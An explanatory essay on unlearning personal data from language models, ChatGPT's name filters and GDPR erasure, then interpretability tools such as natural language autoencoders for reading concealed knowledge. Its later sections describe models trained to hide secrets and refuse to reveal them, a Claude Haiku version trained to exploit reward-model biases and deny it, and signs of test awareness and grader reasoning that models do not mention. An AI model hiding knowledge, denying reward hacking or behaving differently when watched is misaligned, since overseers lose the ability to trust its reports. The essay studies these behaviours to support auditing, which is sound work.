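A person might want a company to delete their records from a model but still use the model to summarise those records. The model must forget the information but still be able to use it when it appears in a prompt. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (*Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, 2026) tested this with six unlearning methods on Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B. They made the models forget some of TOFU's invented authors, then asked about those authors with the answer in the prompt.

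On Gemma, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. RMU was among the best at preventing recall but almost completely destroyed the model's ability to use the supplied text. When asked how one author drew on his native Kuwait, the RMU model kept repeating the syllable "den", although the prompt contained the answer.

Peng and colleagues' remedy is an extra term in the training loss that penalises differences between the unlearned and original models' predictions on prompts that include the removed fact. Across three unlearning methods, the average score for using facts supplied in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3, where 1 is perfect. Scores for answering without the supplied text changed by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average, so the models had still forgotten about as much as before.

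Peng and colleagues did not test ERUF or the method of Yamashita and colleagues. Both could have trouble with this task, for different reasons. A model that treats a name as unknown might refuse to answer instead of using the text it was given. ERUF penalises the tokens of the person's name, so the model might avoid writing the name even when the user has just supplied it.

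## Name filters in ChatGPT and the right to erasure

ERUF and similar methods change how a model responds to a name. For ChatGPT, OpenAI has used a much simpler filter that ends the conversation when certain names come up and leaves the model unchanged. Users discovered it by chance over the weekend of 30 November 2024.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT refused to respond and ended the chat if a prompt contained the name "David Mayer". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names with a similar effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names caused no problems in OpenAI's API or its test site for developers, according to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database (2024).

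ChatGPT had made false accusations against at least two of these people. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue. According to eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and this may be when the first name filter appeared. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT had also linked Turley, a law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal that never happened.

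The reasons for filtering the other names are less clear. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, has spoken extensively about the right to be forgotten, and Scorza was on the board of Italy's data protection authority. Mind Matters speculates that each may have formally asked for limits on information about him.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI then unblocked "David Mayer", but several other names still triggered an error message, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. These reports describe ChatGPT in December 2024, and the names it blocks may have changed since then.

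Microsoft's Bing Copilot had a similar filter. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, describe the case of Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who reports on court cases. In August 2024, Copilot presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered and gave out his phone number and home address. The remedy was a filter that stopped Copilot from using his name at all.

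### What a name filter can protect

When users asked "Who is David Mayer?", ChatGPT began an answer, then deleted it and showed an error message. The API had no such problem, so OpenAI's models could evidently still write the name, and a separate part of ChatGPT blocked it. If these models retrieve facts as smaller ones do, they had already retrieved any facts they stored about David Mayer before the filter acted.

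The filter gave Hood some protection, because ChatGPT could no longer repeat the bribery story to someone who asked about him by name. Simple tricks didn't get around it, such as TechSpot's example of entering a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it. But a filter that looks for a name would probably miss an answer that describes Hood without naming him, and ChatGPT's filter didn't apply when people used the models through the API.

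The filter also affected everyone with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. Even for the intended person, a name filter hides true information along with false. Magnussen and Böhme point out that readers and possible employers might no longer find Bernklau's work. They call such filters a quick fix that doesn't solve the underlying problem.

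### Whether a model holds personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It requires organisations to keep such data accurate. It also gives people the right to have their data corrected (rectification) and, under certain conditions, deleted (erasure). Regulators disagree about whether these rights apply to a model's weights.

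The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models don't store personal data. Its example is an invented woman, Mia Müller, whose name enters the model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns how these tokens relate to each other, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". The EU's highest court has found vehicle identification numbers and exam answers to be personal data. Those items point to a particular person, but the paper says that tokens and the learned relationships between them do not.

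The authority also argues that when a model outputs a correct personal detail, the match might be a coincidence, and that checking this requires access to the training data. Deliberately extracting training data also takes expertise and money, and may be illegal. EU case law counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort.

The technical part of this argument fits poorly with the experiments on famous people, in which models retrieved facts about a particular person, not just patterns linking the fragments of a name. The Hamburg authority also describes the token vectors as the model's learned knowledge, but Geva and colleagues traced most of the attributes to the MLPs. The authority's point about coincidence is stronger, especially for private people, whose details a model may guess.

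The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view five months later. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data, given all the means that someone might reasonably use:

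- extracting the person's data directly from the model
- obtaining the data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident

Regulators have to decide this case by case, and a public model may need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. The board adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. This caution is sensible because RMU looked successful under some probes and failed under others.

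Lölfing, a lawyer, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects national authorities to reach different conclusions. VISCHER, a law firm, takes a position between Hamburg's and the EDPB's. It thinks a model contains only a few personal details, which it memorised because they occurred often in the training data, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. This may underestimate how much large models hold, since Calderon and colleagues found many obscure facts in them.

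### What erasure would require

If the Hamburg authority is right, a person can demand correction or deletion only in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A reliable output filter could then be enough for erasure. It wouldn't be enough for rectification, because someone who wants the chatbot to give their correct date of birth gains nothing if it refuses to mention them. The authority also concludes that a company may lawfully use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

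Under the EDPB's approach, a filter can make data harder to obtain through queries, but the board notes that such measures may not affect direct extraction. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to delete part of the training data or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider alternatives such as retraining. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even if the training was unlawful.

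The EDPB doesn't settle whether a change made after the model retrieves a fact can count as erasure. Its examples of extra safeguards include output filters and techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training. It suggests these for developers who need to show that their interest in using the data outweighs people's rights, not as a definition of erasure. It also lists removal and suppression together, which leaves open whether the fact has to disappear from the hidden states.

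The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) shows what a person could get from OpenAI in practice. A Dutch complainant had asked for a copy of all personal data used to train OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it has no index of training data by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this wouldn't find every mention of someone. It found no instance of the complainant's email address and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs.

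The regulator closed the case when the complainant did not respond further. The record contains no ruling on whether the existing weights held the complainant's data, and OpenAI's promise covers only later models. The promise is still useful because data that a model never trains on needs no unlearning. But a filter that finds only verified identifiers will miss many sentences about the same person that don't contain them.

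### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

noyb, an Austrian non-profit organisation for data protection, has brought two complaints that test the right to accurate data. The first, from April 2024, concerns a false date of birth. Fortune (2024) reports that the unnamed public figure in the complaint is Max Schrems, noyb's founder. He asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI told him that this was impossible. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI explained that it could block certain prompts but not correct the date.

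noyb filed this complaint in Austria. The case history in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not its responsibility alone, and that the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as pending two years and five months after filing.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure. According to noyb (2025), he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never faced a criminal charge. But he does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where the story is set, and the age gap between the two boys in the story is close to a real one in his family.

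noyb asks the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. Ireland has since become the lead authority in this case too, and noyb lists it as pending one year and eight months after filing. ChatGPT no longer tells the story, according to heise online, which cites noyb's explanation that the chatbot now searches the web. This changes what ChatGPT reads before it answers, and the underlying model might still invent something when it doesn't search.

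Unlearning is an awkward remedy for Holmen because the murder story was probably never in the training data. There may be no stored fact to remove, only a tendency to invent a biography for a name the model has little information about. Ferrando and colleagues produced similar inventions by making Gemma treat a non-existent player as known. Holmen would be better served by a model that classified "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" as unknown and declined to answer than by one with a particular fact removed. This wouldn't help Schrems, because ChatGPT does have information about him and he wants it to stop giving a wrong date.

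Courts have given little guidance so far on whether language models store personal data. The EU's highest court had not ruled on the question when the Hamburg authority published its paper in July 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that on 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's authority had imposed on OpenAI. The fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. The authority had objected to the legal basis for training, among other things. The court had not yet published its reasoning, so the annulment can't be read as a ruling on what the weights contain.

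### What models produce about private people

Holmen's case is one anecdote, and most measurements of retrieval use celebrities. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) introduced *WikiMem*, a dataset covering 243 kinds of personal attribute. In tests on 15 models, memorisation increased with a person's presence on the web and with model size. But everyone in the dataset has an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, so the dataset leaves out most private individuals.

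Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted the method for ordinary people. The basic idea is to measure how much a name raises the probability of an attribute $v$, such as a place of residence, compared with a sentence about nobody in particular:

$$\log P(v \mid \text{“[name]'s residence is”}) - \log P(v \mid \text{“This person's residence is”})$$

Such scores reliably separated famous people from invented ones in all eight models tested. GPT-4o was then tested on ordinary EU residents in two studies with 303 participants. The model was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 attributes. The 11 included gender, hair and eye colour, languages and sexual orientation. Of the participants, 72% said they wanted control over what models associate with their name.

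The result doesn't show that GPT-4o had stored facts about these people, because it could have guessed many of the answers. A first name often reveals gender, a full name suggests which languages someone speaks, and a model that always guesses the most common sexual orientation will usually be right. Staufer and Morehouse point out that accuracy stayed high for less common traits such as blue eyes, but blue eyes are common in parts of Europe, and a name can indicate where someone's family comes from. A better control would be an invented person with the same first name or surname, as in Wang and Song's study of celebrities.

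A model's correct guess about someone's sexual orientation may be as harmful to them as a memorised fact. The EDPB recognises that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. The difference between memorising and guessing matters to engineers because a memorised address can in principle be removed, but a guess from a name draws on general knowledge that the model needs for other purposes.

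### Four kinds of exposure

Whether a remedy protects someone depends on who has access to which parts of the system. The table compares a name filter like ChatGPT's with output-level unlearning and upstream removal.

| Exposure | Name filter | Output-level unlearning | Upstream removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user sees only the answers | Helps when the answer contains the name | Often enough, though unusual prompts may get around it | Helps, but may damage other knowledge |
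| A service shares embeddings or hidden states | No help | Helps only if the shared vectors come from after the change | Best option, if the fact is really gone |
| Anyone can download the weights | No help | Weak, because retraining often restores the fact | Better in some tests, but not reliably |
| A recalled attribute influences a decision | No help | May leave the influence in place | Helps with facts about the person, but not with guesses from the name |

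Unlike a name filter, output-level unlearning in a chatbot can cover questions that describe a person without naming them. It also spares other people with the same name if the training distinguishes between them. A provider can use both and fix either one when a new prompt gets through.

Some services give customers an embedding of a text, which is a vector for search or classification. An embedding of a job application could contain facts about the applicant that the application didn't mention. A customer could train a probe to predict occupation, using people whose occupations are already public, and apply it to everyone else. Unlearning would not affect this probe if it changed only layers after the one that supplies the embedding. A change at or before that layer could defeat the probe, but the provider should test the result with several kinds of probe.

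Erasure is hardest when a model's weights are public. The name filter is a separate program, so people who download the weights don't get it. In Deeb and Roger's tests, retraining after unlearning restored most of the original accuracy, even when the unlearning method was RMU, which changes only early layers. The erasure in the LACUNA experiments withstood such attacks, but it relied on knowing which weights held the data, and nobody knows that for a real person in an ordinary model. Training a new model without the data is safer, but it doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

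An output filter can't prevent a decision based on recalled attributes, because neither the name nor the attribute has to appear in the answer. Gemini's leadership ratings in Wang and Song's annotation study, for example, were only numbers. Replacing names with placeholders, as Wang and Song did, requires software to recognise names, which is difficult. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 real names that are easy to mistake for something else. Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study conversations without exposing private details, was up to four times as likely to miss these names when the surrounding text contained harmless phrases that look like instructions.

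Upstream removal would stop a model from using what it knows about a particular applicant, but the applicant's first name could still influence the decision. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) studies how models process first names, which it groups by gender and ethnicity using Florida voter records. The paper stresses that a name's associations with gender and ethnicity are averages over everyone who has the name and do not determine anything about an individual. One person's erasure request cannot remove these associations, because they don't come from that person's data alone.

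## Reading concealed knowledge from activations

Information that survives in a model's hidden states, or activations, is a problem for someone who wants a fact removed, but it is useful to an auditor looking for knowledge the model doesn't reveal. Several research teams have built tools that read such knowledge from activations. They often test the tools on models they have trained to keep a secret, because they then know the right answer.

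Eager retrieval makes these results harder to interpret. When an auditor decodes a fact from the activations at a person's name, the fact may be there only because the model has just processed the name.

### Models that keep a secret

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced a model that plays the game Taboo. It gives hints about a secret word but never says the word, even when the user guesses it. The training data don't contain the word, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

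*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compared methods for uncovering three kinds of secret. The Taboo models, versions of Gemma 2 9B, learned the secret word "gold", "moon" or "flag" from 300 conversations. Another version of Gemma learned the user's gender from 500 answers that assumed it, for example by recommending the daily amount of iron for a woman. A version of Llama 3.3 70B learned to obey instructions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. All the models were also trained to refuse to reveal what they knew.

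A smaller model then guessed the secret, given the kind of secret to look for, one prompt, the answer to it and the output of one reading method. When the prompt was an ordinary request for a hint, the guesser found the Taboo word 42% of the time from the hint alone and 84% when it was also given the top tokens from the logit lens. Its accuracy fell to 19% when the tokens came from the original Gemma, which had no secret, so the useful information came from training the model on the secret.

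Direct requests for the secret were harder, because a refusal reveals nothing about the secret. The table shows the results for these requests as percentages of correct guesses, except for the hidden instruction, where the figures are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| What the guesser saw besides the prompt and answer | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
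|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Top logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens whose starting vectors resemble the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of active sparse autoencoder latents | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| An answer that the researchers began with words like "My secret is:" | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| A guess that the model wrote in the user's place | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

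The last two methods need no access to activations, and they worked best. Their success suggests that the training mainly taught the models not to reveal the secret when answering as the assistant. That is a downstream change, much like unlearning that suppresses an answer.

Every method nearly failed on direct requests for the Taboo word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse without accessing the word, so the activations contain it in only some runs. This is the reverse of the problem with names, because a request for "the secret word" contains no name to trigger a lookup. A reading tool may therefore find nothing even though the weights still hold the secret.

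The activation-based methods looked much better on the Taboo models in an earlier draft of the paper, for which the researchers had trained the models on almost nothing but the secret. This biased the models' activations towards it. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. A secret that a model picks up in ordinary training might be even harder to read, because it could be spread more widely through the network.

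### Facts that a model encodes but fails to state

Models also fail to state facts that nobody trained them to conceal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They then defined the model's knowledge as

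$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and $S$ is a score for how likely an answer is to be right. $K$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. The internal score comes from a linear probe applied to the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer.

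One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer did so in only three, because it put "BMW" above "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" below all four incorrect answers.

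On average, models had 40% more knowledge by the internal score than by the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where no other correct answer appeared either and the model gave the right one a probability below 1%.

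The probe only recognises a correct answer that someone supplies, which is weaker than reading "Volvo Buses" from the hidden state before anyone has proposed it. The added correct answers came from a database and the wrong ones from the model, so the probe might partly respond to that difference. Although the paper calls this knowledge "hidden", nothing in the experiment suggests that the models were withholding it.

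### Describing an activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a short text, whereas the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the attribute lens all produce lists of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built an NLA from two copies of the model under study (the target model).

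The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's starting vector. It writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, without the original text or activation, and tries to produce the same activation. Training reduces the average error

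$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\text{AV}$ the verbaliser, $z$ its description and $\text{AR}$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description earns more reward the smaller the error it leads to.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

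$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

It is 0 for a system that always returns the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can lower this error without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise text by imagining what a language model would be "thinking" at a given point in it, and first trained both copies on these summaries. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to this style. The descriptions' confident tone therefore comes from another model's guesses and doesn't show that they are accurate.

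The descriptions have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka and long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

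The descriptions also contain many false claims, and the proportion of false claims hardly changed during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details such as names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

### When descriptions do better than questions

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether an NLA can reveal something that the target model can't report when asked. The test used English essays by people with nine different native languages. Qwen3-8B had to identify the writer's native language, either from the essay or from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations at random points in the essay. It was asked in 32 different ways, and for almost every wording it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the essay. The same was true for the age of blog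 authors and for the period of books written between 1700 and 1920.

Bazzani and Mossing conclude that the model has latent knowledge of these attributes. All of them help predict the next word, but chat training probably doesn't teach a model to state them. The verbaliser could also explain part of the gain, since its training rewards it for inferring as much as it can from an activation. It might have become better than the chat model at recognising the native language from the same clues. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so descriptions may add less for stronger models.

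The choice of activation also mattered in these experiments. The NLA was trained on layer 24, but for six Taboo words it revealed the secret more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. It mentioned Taboo words far more often when given activations from the start of the assistant's turn than from anywhere else. But when Qwen made up a fact because a tool was broken, signs of this were about equally common throughout the made-up passage.

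An improved version reads 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier positions. At the end of training, it is also rewarded for claims that another model can confirm from the text. It did better than the original on most tests. Descriptions of historical period and of the techniques behind mathematical answers became less informative after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

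### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a single model that answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the target. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains how it receives the activation $h$. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer the token's hidden state $r$ changes to

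$$r + \|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

so the addition is exactly as long as $r$. The oracle learns from questions with known answers, for instance about instructions that the target received, and from predicting the tokens around the activation. It has no reconstruction step.

A direct question is convenient but can suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a user is Russian can guess from the question, whereas an NLA has no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked to explain a model's answer about bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated reason about memorable brand names.

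### Why "German" at "Angela Merkel" proves little

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model is concealing what it knows about Angela Merkel, and an NLA's description of the activation at "Merkel" mentions German. The model could be using this fact or hiding it. It could also retrieve "German" whenever it reads her name, even in a sentence about a restaurant. Or the activation might only identify her, and the verbaliser might add the language from its own knowledge.

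The value of the reading depends on how often it would occur without any concealment. If $C$ means that the model is concealing the fact and $R$ that the description mentions German, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing a fact. If "German" appears in 95% of descriptions when the model is concealing the fact and in 90% when it isn't, seeing the word raises the auditor's estimate only to about 10.5%. If the word appeared in only 5% of descriptions without concealment, seeing it would raise the estimate to about 68%. These numbers are invented, but eager retrieval makes the first case more likely for prominent facts about famous people.

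It is hard to rule out the verbaliser's own knowledge as the source of a fact in its description, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target and has learned the same facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation contains. In one example, the verbaliser described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a specific source that didn't appear in the text.

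That claim was false about the text, but it may have described the activation correctly, because the target could have retrieved the name of this source during enrichment. Deleting false but related claims from descriptions worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, as we would expect if the activations contained some of these associations, but the difference was noisy.

The reconstructor can't easily show whether the target retrieved a fact about a name. It contains the early layers that look up facts, so it probably retrieves "German" itself when it reads "Angela Merkel" in a description. Deleting "German" from the description might then barely change the reconstruction, whether or not the target had retrieved the fact.

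The same problem would affect an NLA used to test unlearning. A verbaliser built from the original model could output a fact that the unlearned model no longer has, while one built from the unlearned model might be unable to output a fact that a probe could still find.

### Controls for a reading at a name

The simplest control is to put the same name in unrelated prompts. If "German" appears as often in the restaurant sentence as in the suspicious conversation, the reading is not evidence of concealment. Concealment is still possible, because a model that always retrieves a fact can use it only some of the time.

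Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a baseline of this kind to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested. They found signs of such awareness in descriptions from two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%). The share was above 5% in 10 of 16 safety and ability tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.

Testing with invented people helps separate knowledge from guesses. If a description also mentions German for a made-up person with a German-sounding name, the spelling of Merkel's name may explain her result. Wang and Song applied the same reasoning to labels when they compared celebrities with control names.

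A stricter control uses facts that only the target model was trained on. A researcher could make a verbaliser from the original model, then train the target on statements that an invented person with a German-sounding name is a native Welsh speaker. The verbaliser couldn't get "Welsh" from its own training, and the name would suggest "German".

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, came close to this with Taboo models. They used NLAs built for the original models, which had never learned which word was secret. They also subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's for the same text:

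$$\Delta = h_{\text{Taboo}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

The subtraction should cancel whatever both models retrieve at a name and leave what training on the secret added. Descriptions of $\Delta$ revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

They used word analogies, such as king − man + woman, to test whether a verbaliser can handle such arithmetic. At the best position, descriptions of the combined activation named the expected word ("queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. Even for analogies where the third word's activation alone never led to the expected answer, the combined activation did so 77% to 82% of the time.

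The secret word was easiest to read at positions before the user's prompt. The activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so they can't show that the model is concealing the word in response to a question. Training on the secret had apparently made the word available all the time, much as a name makes some facts available in every sentence where it appears. This control addresses the verbaliser's knowledge but doesn't show whether the target is using the secret.

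Another audit shows why the verbaliser's starting point matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. This version had then learned to exploit these biases and deny doing so. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although the data used to train the NLA never mentioned it. But the NLA started as a copy of this Haiku model, so its weights already contained information about the study.

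This was still a success for the auditor, because the target's weights contained the same knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the activation contained the name of the study. The verbaliser's memory probably doesn't fully explain the result, though, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### Changing the activation

Intervention is the best test of whether the model uses what a description reports. An NLA makes this fairly simple. The researcher edits the description, runs the old and new versions through the reconstructor and adds the difference $\Delta$ to the original activation:

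$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but Claude's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't just add the word the researchers wanted to see. However, Claude's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public API.

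An auditor could change "German" to "French" in the model's activations for Merkel and check whether its behaviour changes in the conversation under investigation. The auditor should also add random vectors of the same size and try the edit in unrelated sentences, because a strong enough vector can force an answer the model wouldn't otherwise give, as ROME's edits do. A clear effect would show only that the model uses the fact, so to establish concealment the auditor would also need evidence that the model withholds or denies the fact when asked.

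### What a good reconstruction leaves untested

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal itself, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They prefer the standard of earlier work, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal signal for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This test could have exposed a wrong explanation.

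They also question what the tests of awareness showed. The activation might represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, which would vary with the test conditions just as a belief about being tested would. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" might also work like an extra instruction, in which case it wouldn't show that Claude held a belief about rewards.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions correctly. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "French" and "German" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor reversed the swap. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a reader would get Merkel's language wrong.

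The main weakness of NLAs in practice was that their descriptions lacked detail. Denamganaï tested NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on 96 and 93 real conversations, respectively. A language model had to pick the true account of each conversation from a set of fluent alternatives in which one or two claims were false. Scores were scaled so that 0% was the result with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. The language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA's descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens.

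The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen. They might therefore show that a text is about a German politician but not distinguish a true claim about her from a similar false one.

In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and the NLA descriptions had to reveal whether the hint had decided the answer. Reading the conversation can't settle this, so Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint. A linear probe found the information in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that neither their improvements nor longer training helped much on a similar test. They suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, but the probe result suggests that the information was present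 at least in Denamganaï's test.

### Use in audits and monitoring

Anthropic uses such tools despite these problems. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs are commonly used to audit models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

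According to the same statement, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write down less of their reasoning, monitors that read only text will miss more of it.

Tools that get many details wrong are best used to support an investigator who can check flagged cases by other means. These checks give less protection against missed cases, because nobody investigates a conversation that no monitor has flagged.
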